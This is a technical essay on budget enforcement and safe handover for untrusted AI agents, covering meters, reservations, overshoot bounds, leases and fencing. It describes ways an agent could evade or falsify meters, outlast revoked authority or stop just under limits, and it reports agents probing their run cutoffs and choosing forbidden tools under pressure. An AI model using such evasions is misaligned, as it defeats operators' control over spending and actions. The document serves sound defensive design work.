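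Even an exact token count leaves much of an agent's activity unmeasured. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an internal budget, which covers the model's computation, from an external one, which covers the resources its actions commit, such as money, time or stock. In the paper's simulated warehouse, an agent orders goods over 24 weeks. A short reply can place a large order, so a token limit does little to control the cost of the stock.

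Processor time is the total time a computer's processor cores spend running a program. A program that sleeps for ten minutes uses almost none, while one that keeps eight cores busy for a minute uses eight minutes. It is therefore hard to predict when an agent with a processor-time budget will stop.

Agents also start other programs (child processes), which can start more. On Unix-like systems, the standard figures add a child's processor time to its parent's only after the child has ended and the parent has collected its result. A meter that reads only the agent's main process may record a few seconds of processor time while a child runs for hours. The remedy is to place the agent and all its descendants in one group from the start and have the operating system count the group's total processor time.

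*Agent libOS* confines the whole process tree to a group before it runs agent-written tools. Its budgets can cover the elapsed time, processor time and peak memory of these processes. A job that the agent starts on a remote computer falls outside the group and needs its own meter.

### Estimates, reports and bills

The meter can estimate the cost of a model call from the number of tokens and a price list. The provider also reports the usage with its reply and sends a bill later. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million. A call with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens then costs 3 cents. If the provider raises its prices by 20 percent and nobody updates the price list, the meter will still record 3 cents for a call that costs 3.6 cents, and a $5 budget will allow $6 of spending.

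Khan says that client-side meters assume stable prices and truthful usage reports, and cites four issue reports of missing usage figures in one agent framework, Pydantic AI. Cancelled replies are a particular problem because the final message with the token count may never arrive. If the meter treated a missing figure as zero, an agent that could cancel its own replies could generate most of each one without it counting against the budget. Charging the full reservation avoids this.

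The bill shows what the company owes, but it comes too late to stop a run. Microsoft makes the same criticism of monthly caps that act on a total known only afterwards. The operator can still use the bill to check the meter and correct the prices for later runs, although the bill and the meter may count different things. *Agent libOS*, for instance, may count several attempts to reach a provider as one call, and warns that its counters do not represent billing or money spent.

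Card payments have a similar gap. The bank first authorises an amount and holds it. The money moves at settlement, often days later, and the amount can differ. If the accounts agent books a hotel for a colleague, the bank may authorise $200 and the hotel may then charge $225 at settlement because it added a meal. An order that ships in parts may settle in several payments. If an authorisation lapses, the card's available balance goes up again, although a late settlement can still arrive.

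The available balance is therefore a poor measure of what the agent has spent. The meter should charge the authorised amount to the agent's budget immediately, add any excess when the payment settles, and keep the charge until the bank or seller confirms that no payment will follow. If the final price can rise, the meter should set aside more than the authorised amount.

### One call, many effects

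Counting actions requires no price data, but it works only if each counted action has a similar effect. Microsoft observes that a single reasoning-heavy step can use thousands of tokens, so a limit on steps does not limit dollars spent. Khan measured the difference by running the same faulty retry loop under several kinds of limit, with a spending cap of about half a cent. Limits on rounds or turns let spending exceed the cap by as much as 1,395 percent with the most verbose provider.

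The meter should also count failed tool calls. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) plans searches under a tool budget, deducting one unit for a successful call and nothing for a failed one. An untrusted agent could make unlimited failed calls under this rule, and a payment request that times out may still have gone through.

A single successful call may have many effects. If the accounts agent uploads a file that pays 200 suppliers, a framework records one tool call, but the payment service can record all 200 payments with their amounts and recipients. A mail server can count recipients, and a database can count changed rows. Where a service cannot count effects, the operator can offer a narrower tool, such as one that accepts only one payment per call.

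### Falsifying a meter and exploiting an accurate one

An agent falsifies a meter when it makes the count lower than its actual consumption of what the meter is supposed to measure. It exploits an accurate meter when the important consumption or damage is something the meter doesn't count. Protecting the count better helps only against falsification.

The agent must not be able to write the count of its consumption or anything used to compute it, including the price list, the clock, the run identifier and the budget itself. Microsoft also keeps AI models out of enforcement and uses fixed rules that compare numbers, because the model under control should not help decide whether to stop. If a new model is missing from the price list and the software assumes a price of zero, the agent can use that model without limit, so the gate should refuse any use that has no price.

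Comparing two independent meters can reveal tampering and gaps. Suppose a run has its own key, and the gateway records 118 model calls while the provider records 130. Either the gateway has lost records or somebody has used the key to make 12 calls that bypassed it. During the run, the operator can count the larger figure against the budget and stop the agent if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. The comparison works only if the meters have separate sources, because a framework that copies its figures from the provider's reports will match them even when they are wrong. Even independent meters can miss the same usage. For example, neither the gateway nor the provider would record calls to a model running on the company's own computers.

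An agent can get around a meter by moving work into a channel the meter does not cover. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes a simulated negotiation in which the clock advances according to the number of words in each message, at the pace of human speech. The clock does not count reasoning tokens or the structured offer sent with the message. This suits a study of negotiation, but if a real budget were measured this way, an agent could reason at any length without using any of it.

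The operator can close such channels by giving the gateway the only copy of every credential and blocking all other network connections. A meter inside the agent's program cannot close them alone, because code outside the trusted part of the program can bypass it, as Khan notes. The threat is realistic, since Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a public investigation that reported agents probing when their runs would end.

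Some harmful actions use little of the budget. Changing a supplier's bank details, for example, uses about as much of the accounts agent's budget as looking them up. The operator could deduct more for actions with more serious consequences, such as one unit for reading a record, ten for making a payment and fifty for changing bank details. But somebody would then have to rank actions by the harm they might do, and a budget is attractive partly because it avoids that judgement. For a few dangerous actions, requiring human approval is simpler and stricter.

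An agent can also stay just under the limit. If it declares the job finished after 49 of its 50 tool calls, there is no handover, and its work goes through as normal. The operator should run the same checks at the end of every run, however much of the budget is left. To limit an agent that makes 49 calls in each of ten runs, the operator also needs a budget that covers all ten.

### How agents behave when they can see the budget

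Showing an agent its remaining budget can help it plan. Liu and colleagues tested this with web-search agents by adding a note of the calls used and remaining after each tool result. Without the note, the agents made little use of larger budgets. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool increased the average number of searches per question by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.8 to 14.2.

With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the note raised the share of correct answers from 10.3 to 12.8 percent and the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The note made the agent use more of its allowance, and its accuracy matched that of an agent with no note and a limit of 100, which cost 9.9 cents per question. The note also included an instruction to make the best use of resources, and the first note included advice on using tools at different budget levels, so the numbers in the note may not fully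 explain the change.

The effect is larger for time. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer with a limit of four to six minutes. They reached agreement in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the limit only at the start, and in 97 when they were shown the remaining time at every turn. With a limit of five turns instead, they agreed 99 percent of the time, so they could negotiate well enough but had much more trouble with a limit in seconds. In some follow-up tests, a verbal cue about urgency worked better than the number of seconds, which suggests that part of the benefit came from prompting the agents to act.

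Agents that can see their usage still predict their future needs poorly. Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, then replayed each run up to successive points and showed the model its cumulative use. The model had to estimate how much more it would use or say the task was impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was used.

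Stopping at the agent's first prediction of failure would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent's warning is therefore a useful reason to hand over early. But warnings often come late, so the operator cannot count on the agent to leave enough budget for an orderly finish.

Newer models can follow a time target closely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set period, from a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. Fable tended to overrun short requests and stop early on long ones. In 41 of nearly 2,000 runs, the agent worked until it reached an undisclosed cutoff, set at twice the longest period requested for the task.

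When the agent stopped close to the requested time, it had not always been doing useful work. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, there were 14 in which the agent apparently finished and then slept, and 74 in which it rechecked earlier work. Sleeping until the requested time is not evidence of bad intent, because the agent was told to work for the full period. But an agent that can hit a time target this closely could also stop just before a limit.

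A visible budget may also pressure an agent to cut corners. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that an agent with too few steps left for its safety checks must either skip them or fail the task. In their preliminary test, agents broke more of the task's rules when runs became longer and tools less reliable, but the test did not vary a displayed budget.

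*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) sent models increasingly urgent messages, some about time limits or scarce resources, while a safe tool kept failing and a forbidden one would have worked. Under pressure, the models chose the forbidden tool much more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79 percent of cases. Because the safe tool never worked, these results overstate what a tight budget alone would do. The models also date from 2025.

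The operator can remove the reward for skipping required checks by giving them a separate budget, so that skipping one does not free up budget for the task, and by having the gate block any payment that has not passed its check. Hiding the budget would not solve the problem, because the accounts agent can count its own tool calls, and an agent that does not know its limit may lose control halfway through a ledger entry.

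## When the limit is checked and how far an agent can overshoot it

An agent can exceed its budget even with an accurate meter if the gate checks the count too late, as happened in Ye and Tan's test of a three-agent chain.

A gate can check the budget before a call by reserving the most the call could use. It can check between turns, when the last call's actual usage is known. It can also interrupt a running call or check billing data every few hours. This choice determines how far consumption can exceed the budget and how much work the gate blocks even though the budget would have covered it.

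### The bound on overshoot

Suppose the gate admits an action whenever the count is below the budget *B*, and the meter adds the charge when the action ends. Let *c* be the largest possible charge for one action, and let *k* agents work in parallel, each on one action at a time. When the gate admits the last action of the run, the count is still below *B*. At most *k* actions are then in progress, including the new one, and each will add at most *c*. Therefore

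total ≤ *B* + *k*·*c*

Suppose the accounts agent divides its queue among three sub-agents and waits for them to finish. With a budget of $5 and a maximum charge of $0.40 per call, they can spend at most $5 + 3 × $0.40 = $6.20. If all three start a $0.40 call when the count is $4.99, the run ends at $6.19, one cent below that maximum.

The agent can overshoot by $1.20 whatever the size of its budget. That is 24 percent of a $5 budget but 1.2 percent of a $100 budget, so late checks matter most for small budgets and large single charges.

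Reporting delays add to the overshoot. If a charge appears in the count *L* minutes after the action ends, the gate sees the spending as it stood *L* minutes ago. Let *r* be the highest rate, in dollars per minute, at which completed actions can add charges. When the gate admits the last action, the count is missing at most *r*·*L*, so

total ≤ *B* + *k*·*c* + *r*·*L*

If the three sub-agents together can spend 60 cents a minute and the delay is five minutes, the limit rises by $3, to $9.20.

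Microsoft's TokenOps reads a run's spending before every call. When agents run in separate processes, a strict check has to fetch the count from a shared store, which takes a network round trip each time. To save time, TokenOps by default reads a local copy and sends the true cost to the shared store just after the call, so the copy can miss what other agents have just spent.

Delays are much longer when the count comes from billing data. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes monthly budgets for agents that run on the company's data platform. An administrator sets a limit in credits and attaches small programs that run at set thresholds, for example to send an alert at 80 percent and remove access at 100 percent. The platform calculates usage periodically, so it may take up to eight hours to act after the agent exceeds the budget, or two hours with a low-latency option.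 A change to the tag that links an agent to a budget can also take eight hours to appear.

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the agent spends. The documentation uses an example budget of 10,000 credits a month, or about 14 credits an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour delay adds 111 credits, about 1 percent of the budget. An agent stuck in a loop that spends 100 times as fast could use another 11,100 credits in that time, more than doubling the bill. Periodic checks can therefore control a slow rise in spending, but they protect poorly against an agent that spends this fast.

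### Why a check needs a reservation

Checking before each call does not prevent overshoot if several agents can pass the check at once. Khan showed this with three sub-agents that called Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Their joint budget was 60 thousandths of a cent and each call cost 23 thousandths, so they could afford two calls but not three.

In the first version of the program, each of the three sub-agents checked the count before its call and added the charge afterwards. While the first sub-agent waited for its reply, the other two checked the count, which was still zero, and made their calls. The three charges totaled 69 in all 30 runs.

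Khan also tested three safer designs with the same budget, and none of them overshot in 30 runs each:

- **A locked counter in Python.** Only one sub-agent at a time could use the counter, and it had to reserve 31 units before letting the next one in. The first reservation succeeded. The other two sub-agents were out of luck because two reservations would have come to 62.
- **A locked counter in Rust.** This worked the same way and also admitted one call, although Khan used a shorter, cheaper prompt.
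- **Separate shares in Rust.** Each sub-agent received 20 units of its own. None could reserve 31, so no call ran. When Khan raised the joint budget to 100, each share was 33 units and all three calls went through, for a total of 69.

Khan used the model's least random setting, so the 30 runs were nearly repeats of a single run. They show how the error arises, but not how often it would occur in practice. In further tests, the unsafe version overshot only when the budget was too small for all three calls, so a developer who tested it with a generous budget would not have noticed the problem.

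The safer designs also left money unused. The budget could pay for two calls, but the locked counters allowed one and the separate shares allowed none. A refused sub-agent that waited for the first call to finish would have found 37 units available, enough for a second reservation. A gate should therefore let a call wait while other reservations are outstanding. If it treats the first refusal as a sign that the budget is spent, it may start a handover that a few seconds of waiting would have avoided.

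### Reserve, dispatch and settle

*Agent libOS* distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects an operation that cannot fit within the budget, but it does not set any budget aside, so two operations can both pass and then compete for the same remaining budget. A reservation subtracts the reserved amount from what other operations can use.

Suppose the accounts agent has used 462,000 tokens of a 500,000-token budget, and its next model call can use at most 12,000. The system handles the call in five steps:

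1. **Check.** The system identifies the exact operation and its target, and rejects the call if 12,000 tokens would not fit.
2. **Reserve.** In a single database transaction, it confirms the agent's permission, sets aside one call and 12,000 tokens, and stores a record of the intended call. The database saves all of this or none of it. Nothing has yet gone to the provider.
3. **Dispatch.** The system confirms that the permission and the target are still valid, then sends the request.
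4. **Classify.** It records the call as completed, failed or unknown.
5. **Settle.** If the call used 7,000 tokens, the count rises to 469,000 and the other 5,000 tokens become available again.

This order lets the system work out what to do after a crash. If it finds no stored record of the call, it never sent the request. If it finds a record and can establish that it had not started sending the request, it cancels the call and releases the 12,000 tokens.

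If a crash occurs after dispatch may have begun, *Agent libOS* follows its policy for unclear outcomes. Without a better measurement, it charges all 12,000 tokens, which brings the count to 474,000. It does not resend the request, because repeating a payment request could pay a supplier twice.

Some providers keep receipts that can show what happened to an operation. If the operator has installed a function for looking them up, the system may use it after a restart. It must do this before it clears old reservations of authority, because a receipt may show that the operation never started and that the agent should get its permission back.

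*Agent libOS* passed all six of its crash tests, in which worker processes stopped at different stages while a separate log recorded what reached the provider. The tests required that a restart never lead to a second dispatch. They cover the stages of the protocol, but not every way a real provider might fail.

Settlement can fail after an action has taken effect. For example, if the system sends an email and then fails to update a counter, it cannot undo the email, so it keeps the reservation until it can resolve the failure. The agent still stays within budget if the reservation was at least as large as the actual charge.

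### How much to reserve

A reservation that is too small allows some overshoot. Suppose the gate reserves *q* for each call, but a call can cost as much as *c*, where *c* is larger than *q*. When the gate admits the last call, the settled charges and all outstanding reservations add up to at most *B*. Each of the *k* calls in progress can then exceed its reservation by *c* − *q*, so

total ≤ *B* + *k*·(*c* − *q*)

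If the gate reserves 30 cents for each call that can cost 40, the three sub-agents can spend at most $5.30. The maximum is $6.20 again with no reservation, and $5 if the gate reserves the full 40 cents.

The cost of a model call depends on the number of tokens in the request and the reply. An operator can bound the reply's cost by capping its length and multiplying the cap by the price per token. The request's cost is harder to bound because the provider decides how to divide the request into tokens and may add text of its own. For OpenAI and Groq models, Khan uses the number of bytes in the request as an upper limit on its tokens. For Anthropic models, Khan doubles that number because requests with complicated tool descriptions had up to 1.88 times as many tokens as bytes.

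These cautious estimates typically reserved four to six times the true cost. Over 5,190 calls, the median was 2.5 times, but a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average to 6.2. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to 2.1. Counting tokens with the provider's own method brought reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the true cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. An accounts agent that makes 40 model calls would spend roughly 40 to 70 seconds of its 15 minutes on this counting.

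Khan's test with the faulty retry loop also compared reserving budget before each call with checking spending afterwards. It used a cap of about half a cent and ten runs per provider. With two tools that checked after each call, spending reached between 105 and 168 percent of the cap. With Khan's Rust library, which reserved budget before each call, spending was 12 percent of the cap for OpenAI's model, 34 percent for the model on Groq and zero for Anthropic's. A Python simulation of the same method used rougher estimates, which were too low for requests with tool descriptions. In the simulation, spending with Anthropic's model reached 168 percent of the cap, the same as with the two tools that made no reservation.

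Hidden reasoning can make even a careful estimate too low. According to Khan, providers do not always count reasoning tokens towards the cap on the reply, and a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones. Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens and the operator caps the reply at 1,000 tokens. The gate reserves 1 cent for the output. If the model produces 20,000 reasoning tokens on top of a 1,000-token reply, the output costs 21 cents.

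Nobody can know before a call how many reasoning tokens it will use, so the estimate needs an upper limit. Some providers let the customer set one, and a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to the reservation. Without such a limit, the operator has to allow for a very long chain of reasoning each time. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks with extended reasoning. If a provider's cap covers reasoning as well as the visible reply, the ordinary reservation is enough, so the operator needs to find out what each cap includes.

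Settlement also depends on truthful usage reports, because the gate uses them to decide how much of a reservation to return. Khan simulated providers that underreported usage, with 1,000 runs for each case and a budget of 2 cents. When the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 runs overspent, by an average of 13.9 percent. When it reported a fifth, every run overspent, by an average of 138 percent. In that case, comparing the count with the true bill after every three calls reduced the overspending to 593 runs and an average of 22.9 percent.

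An operator who does not trust the reports can charge the full reservation and never return any of it. Spending then stays within the budget whatever the provider reports, if the estimates are high enough. But if reservations are four to six times the true cost, the agent can do only about a sixth to a quarter of the work.

### The affordable work that reservation refuses

When the gate reserves part of the budget before each call, the agent may have to hand over control with almost a full reservation unspent, so consumption can end up to *q* below the budget. Late checks can instead let consumption exceed the budget by up to *k*·*c*.

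Khan measured the effect in a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for building agents. The trial's 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents without a limit. With a cap of 5 cents, the gate admitted 22 tasks and refused 18, and total spending was 4.04 cents. The completed tasks cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more. But the reservations averaged 5.64 times the true cost, or about 1.04 cents per task, slightly more than the agent had left.

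With a very small budget, the gate may refuse every call. Khan's library spent nothing with Anthropic's model in the half-cent test because the first call's reservation was already larger than the cap. This counts as zero overshoot, even though the agent did no work.

The gate can sometimes make a call smaller instead of refusing it. Microsoft's tool may cap the length of the reply when the call's worst-case cost would exceed the remaining budget. Suppose the accounts agent has 5 cents left and a request of 10,000 tokens costs 2 cents. At $10 per million output tokens, the other 3 cents pay for a reply of up to 3,000 tokens. That may be enough, but a reply cut off partway through a tool request is useless and still costs money.

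The better the operator can predict how much an action will use, the less of the budget its reservation wastes. A tool call adds exactly one to the tool-call count, and the amount of a payment order is usually known before the agent sends it. In those cases the operator can reserve the exact amount, so the reservation doesn't block any action that fits within the budget. Late checks would be far more dangerous for payments than for model fees. If the company caps the accounts agent's payments at $1,000 and the largest possible payment is $900, a single agent could pay out almost $1,900 with late checks.

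Model fees, by contrast, are uncertain but can overshoot the limit only slightly. An operator might reasonably accept up to $1.20 of extra model use to avoid interrupting many runs that could have finished. The operator could therefore require strict reservations for the accounts agent's payments and tool calls, and use a simpler check between turns for its model fees.

### Interrupting a call in progress

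Interrupting an action limits how much it can consume after it starts. This works best for programs that run on the operator's own machine, where other software can stop them at almost any point.

WebAssembly is a program format that lets a host application run code in isolation. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways to stop such code. The first gives the program a supply of "fuel" that it uses up as it executes instructions. The same program with the same fuel always stops at the same place, unless something else about the run is random, so this method suits an operator who wants to reproduce a run exactly. The second stops the program after a set amount of time, which suits an operator who needs it to stop by a certain time. It is faster than counting fuel, with a measured slowdown of about 10 percent, but the stopping point can vary from run to run.

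Fuel does not measure what happens outside the program. In a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2022), the organisation behind Wasmtime, a participant explained that most instructions use one unit of fuel, as does a call to a function in the host application, unless that function is written to deduct more. If the accounts agent's code could make a payment through a host function that deducts nothing extra, the payment would use no more fuel than adding two numbers.

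According to the manual published by Ubuntu, Linux can set a soft limit and a hard limit on a program's processor time. At the soft limit, the system sends a signal that ends the program by default, but the program can catch the signal and continue. Linux then repeats the signal every second until the program reaches the hard limit, when the system kills it. With limits of 60 and 65 seconds, a well-behaved program has five seconds of processor time to save its work. An untrusted program can use those five seconds for anything, so the operator has to treat the hard limit as the real budget.

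Model calls are harder to interrupt because they usually run on a provider's computers. The operator can close the connection, but cannot tell from this when the provider stopped processing the call or how much it will charge. The meter therefore keeps the full reservation, as it does for any cancelled reply, so interrupting a model call can save time but does not free any of the budget.

### Warnings before the hard limit

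Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that traditional resource limits act too late for agents. An operating system kills a program after it exceeds a limit, but by then an agent may have run up a large bill or done something irreversible. Foster calls for systems that predict consumption and intervene before the budget runs out, and for agents that simplify their work or ask for more resources when little is left.

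Reservation already allows early intervention without a forecast, because it needs only an upper bound on how much the next action will use. Asking the agent to simplify its work can make a handover less disruptive, but it depends on the agent's cooperation. With an untrusted agent, the hard limit must still work if the agent ignores the request.

Microsoft's tool uses both kinds of measure. At about 80 percent of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and warns it to answer from what it already has. The switch takes effect even if the agent ignores the warning. The tool halts the run at the cap. In 27 trials, 18 runs finished within the cap without any controls and 26 did with them, and the average cost fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents. The tool has ten policies, including limits on loops and oversized tool results, so the trials do not show how much the warning contributed.

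A warning is useful only if a person or program can act on it before the agents reach the budget. If the warning threshold is *W*, the agents take at least about (*B* − *W*)/*r* minutes to get from there to the budget. For the three accounts sub-agents, a warning at $4 could come as little as 100 seconds before they reach $5. That is enough time for software to react, but not for a manager who checks email once an hour.

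The same calculation shows that warnings based on billing data can come too late. In Snowflake's example, an alert at 80 percent leaves 2,000 credits. That is six days of steady use, but less than an hour and a half for an agent that spends 100 times as fast, so the agent could pass the hard limit before the platform evaluates the warning. Administrators can also set alerts on projected spending. These give more notice of a gradual rise, but the platform evaluates them periodically too, so an agent that suddenly enters a loop can still pass the limit before the next evaluation.

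An operator who cannot reserve can instead stop the agent early enough to absorb the overshoot. To keep the total within *B*, the gate has to stop admitting actions when the count reaches

*B* − *k*·*c* − *r*·*L*

For the three sub-agents, the threshold is $3.80 if the count is always up to date. A five-minute delay lowers it to 80 cents, so the gate would end most runs almost as soon as they began. With a ten-minute delay the result is negative, so no threshold can guarantee that the run stays within $5.

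## Taking control away from the agent and giving it to the fallback

When the count reaches the budget, the simplest response is to stop calling the model. That ends the agent's reasoning, but anything the agent has already started keeps running, so the handover has to deal with that too.

### What carries on after the loop stops

Suppose the accounts agent's loop ends after its fiftieth tool call. A script the agent started earlier may still be writing to the ledger. A job it scheduled for six o'clock will still email suppliers then. The agent's payment credentials still work for its leftover programs and for anyone else who has a copy. The bank may also have accepted a payment order but not yet executed it.

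The operating system can kill the script if the operator placed the agent and all its child processes in one group from the start. Killing the group doesn't remove the scheduled job, because the system's scheduler will start it later as a new process. The operator could search for such jobs, but an untrusted agent may have set one up on another machine. It is safer to revoke the permissions the job needs. The job still runs at six o'clock, but the mail server rejects its emails.

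Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. The agent may also have used its key to create a second one, so the operator needs a record of every permission that came from the agent's original one. *Agent libOS* stores each permission with the chain of permissions it came from. When it starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it leaves out any permission that the operator has since revoked.

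Revoking the agent's authority does not undo a payment order that the bank accepted while that authority was valid. The company can only ask the bank to cancel the order.

### The order of the steps

A handover should follow this order:

1. The gate refuses every new action by the agent.
2. The operator's software revokes the agent's authority at each resource, such as the ledger, the payment service and the mail server.
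3. The software confirms that each resource now refuses the agent.
4. It establishes what the agent has done and what it has left unfinished.
5. The fallback starts work.

Closing the gate is not enough, because a leftover script with its own credentials can contact the ledger directly. The software should read the ledger only after the ledger starts rejecting the agent's requests. Otherwise the script could change an entry just after it was read, and the fallback would act on outdated information. If the fallback started without reading the ledger at all, it might repeat a payment already in progress.

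Confirmation that the agent has lost control has to come from the resources, because an agent process that doesn't answer may have ended but may also be busy or cut off from the network. Similarly, *Agent libOS* never treats a timeout or a dead process as proof that a single action did not happen.

*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) describes a "fail-stop" processor, which would make it easy to hand control to the fallback. It halts before an error becomes visible to other processors, and they can detect the halt and read the part of its storage that survives. An ordinary computer running an agent has none of these properties by itself. The operator can approximate them by revoking the agent's access, getting confirmation from the resources that it is cut off, and keeping a log that the agent cannot alter.

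Handing over control takes time, and a ten-second gap with nothing in control is acceptable for a ledger but not for an aircraft. Simplex systems avoid the gap by sending both controllers' commands through one switch in front of the motors, so flipping it disconnects the old controller and connects the new one at the same time. An office agent has an equivalent switch only if all its actions pass through one gateway that holds every credential.

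### Leases

Revocation fails if the message doesn't get through. Leases avoid this by making authority expire unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced them for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server has to get its approval before anyone changes that file. If the computer has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

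A shorter lease reduces this wait but must be renewed more often. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, ten-second leases cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what it was without leases. Total server traffic was then only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases could have reduced it only slightly more.

The accounts agent could also hold its authority on a ten-second lease, which a monitor renews every few seconds while any budget remains. When the budget runs out, the monitor stops renewing the lease, so the agent's authority ends about ten seconds later even if every revocation message is lost.

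A lease is safe only if there is a known limit to how far the speeds of the server's and holder's clocks differ, though the clocks don't have to show the same time. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat the lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. If the speeds differ by at most 1 percent, the fallback has to wait about 10.1 seconds for a ten-second lease to expire.

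Gray and Cheriton rely on the holder to stop when its lease ends. They exclude Byzantine failures, in which a component may behave in any way, including deceptively. An untrusted agent might keep acting after its lease ends, so the ledger and the payment service have to check the expiry against their own clocks.

### Fencing

Even a program that isn't malicious can act after its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that pauses while it holds a lease, for example because its language runtime is clearing unused memory. Such pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. The lease expires during the pause and a second program takes over, but the first still writes to the shared file when it resumes. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. Messages can also arrive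 late, as in an incident at GitHub where the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a program acquires the lease. Suppose the first program has number 33 and the second has 34. Once the storage service has processed a write with number 34, it rejects the late write with number 33.

Without fencing, the accounts agent and its fallback could cause a double payment. Just before its budget runs out, the agent sends an order to pay a supplier $900, and the network delays the order. The fallback takes over, finds no record of a payment, and passes the invoice to the accounts department, where someone pays it. A minute later the agent's order arrives and the company pays again. With fencing, the agent works under number 7 and the fallback under number 8, so the payment service rejects the agent's late order because it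 carries the older number.

The payment service has to receive number 8 before the operator's software reads the records. In Kleppmann's example, the storage service receives number 34 only with the second program's write, so it would still accept a write numbered 33 that arrived just before. In a handover, the operator's software should send the new number to every resource and read the records only after each resource has acknowledged it. Each of the agent's orders then either appears in the records or is refused.

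An untrusted agent must also not be able to choose its own number, or it would pick 9. To prevent this, the operator's gateway can attach the number to each command, or the service that issues the numbers can sign them.

Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, describes how developers at Google can add fencing to an existing system with just two statements and one extra parameter. One statement acquires the lock, and the other makes the file server reject writes with an outdated number. For servers that cannot check numbers, Chubby offers a "lock-delay", which stops anyone else from taking a failed holder's lock for a set period of up to a minute, so that late messages have time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and the 90-second delay at GitHub would have outlasted it.

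Chubby's locks are also advisory, so a program can change a file without holding the lock. This works for programs that cooperate, but with an untrusted agent, the resource would need to reject any request that lacks a valid fencing number. An outside bank is unlikely to check a customer's fencing numbers, so the company can run its own payment service that checks them and give only that service the bank credentials.

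### The fallback's reserve

The fallback also uses time, money and actions, and the agent must not be able to consume them first. If the operator holds back a reserve *R*, the gate admits an action only if

*n* + *c* ≤ *B* − *R*

where *n* is the count, *c* is the most the action can use, and *B* is the whole budget.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs, has a rule of this kind. Each program uses units of "gas" to run, and any programs it calls use the same supply. *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations* (Buterin, 2016), known as EIP-150, limits how much gas a program can pass on in a call. A program with *N* units left can pass on at most *N* − ⌊*N*/64⌋, or about 63/64 of them, so a caller with 6.4 million units keeps at least 100,000.

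According to *EIP-7069* (Beregszaszi, Bylica and colleagues, 2023), the rule is meant to limit how deeply calls can nest and to leave the caller enough gas to record changes after the called program returns. Buterin estimated that it would limit nesting to about 340 calls in practice.

One 64th of a small supply may be too little to recover with. *EIP-1930* (Sandford, 2019) gives the example of a program that queries another to check whether it supports a certain set of functions, and allows 30,000 units of gas for the response. If the caller has slightly too little gas to provide all 30,000, the other program may run out before it responds. The caller then has at most 476 units left, which can be enough for it to continue and wrongly treat the failure as a no.

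The caller can't do much else with 476 units of gas. Under EIP-150, a storage read uses 200 units and a call uses 700, so the caller could read from storage twice but couldn't make another call. A later Ethereum proposal also disallows storage writes when little gas is left, so the caller may not even be able to record the failure.

If recovery takes *F* units, the caller needs at least 64*F* before the call to be sure of keeping enough. One 64th of the accounts agent's 15 minutes is 14 seconds, but its fallback needs 30 seconds. The agent would need a 32-minute budget for the rule to leave enough time. One 64th of 50 tool calls is less than one call, so it rounds down to zero.

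A fixed minimum works better for small budgets. Beregszaszi and colleagues proposed that the caller keep one 64th of its gas or 5,000 units, whichever is larger. If this left fewer than 2,300 units for the other program, the call would fail before that program started, but the proposal has stalled. MegaETH's *Gas Forwarding* describes a newer blockchain on which the caller keeps 2 percent, mainly to limit how deeply calls can nest when gas supplies are much larger. That amount still shrinks with the budget.

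The reserve has to cover everything the fallback uses. If the agent and the fallback share a database that accepts 20 connections, the agent can take all 20 and lock the fallback out. The fallback needs its own database connection, credentials, and quota with each service.

### Running out of time as the signal

In 1979, Campbell, Horton and Belford proposed a "deadline mechanism" for software that has to respond on time, such as the control programs of spacecraft. *A Project To Investigate Mechanisms and Methodologies for the Design and Construction* (Campbell, 1979) summarises the design, in which each task has a primary algorithm, which gives a good result, and a short alternate, which finishes within a known time. In a computer network, for example, the primary might look for the best route under the current load, while the alternate takes any available route. The system guarantees that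 one of them finishes before the deadline.

If the primary's running time is uncertain, the schedule has to leave room for the alternate after it. In one of the report's examples, a task must produce a result every 10 time units, and its primary and alternate are each allotted 4 units. The primary starts at time 0. If it hasn't finished by time 4, the alternate runs until time 8 and meets the deadline. If the primary does finish, the scheduler can give the alternate's time to other work.

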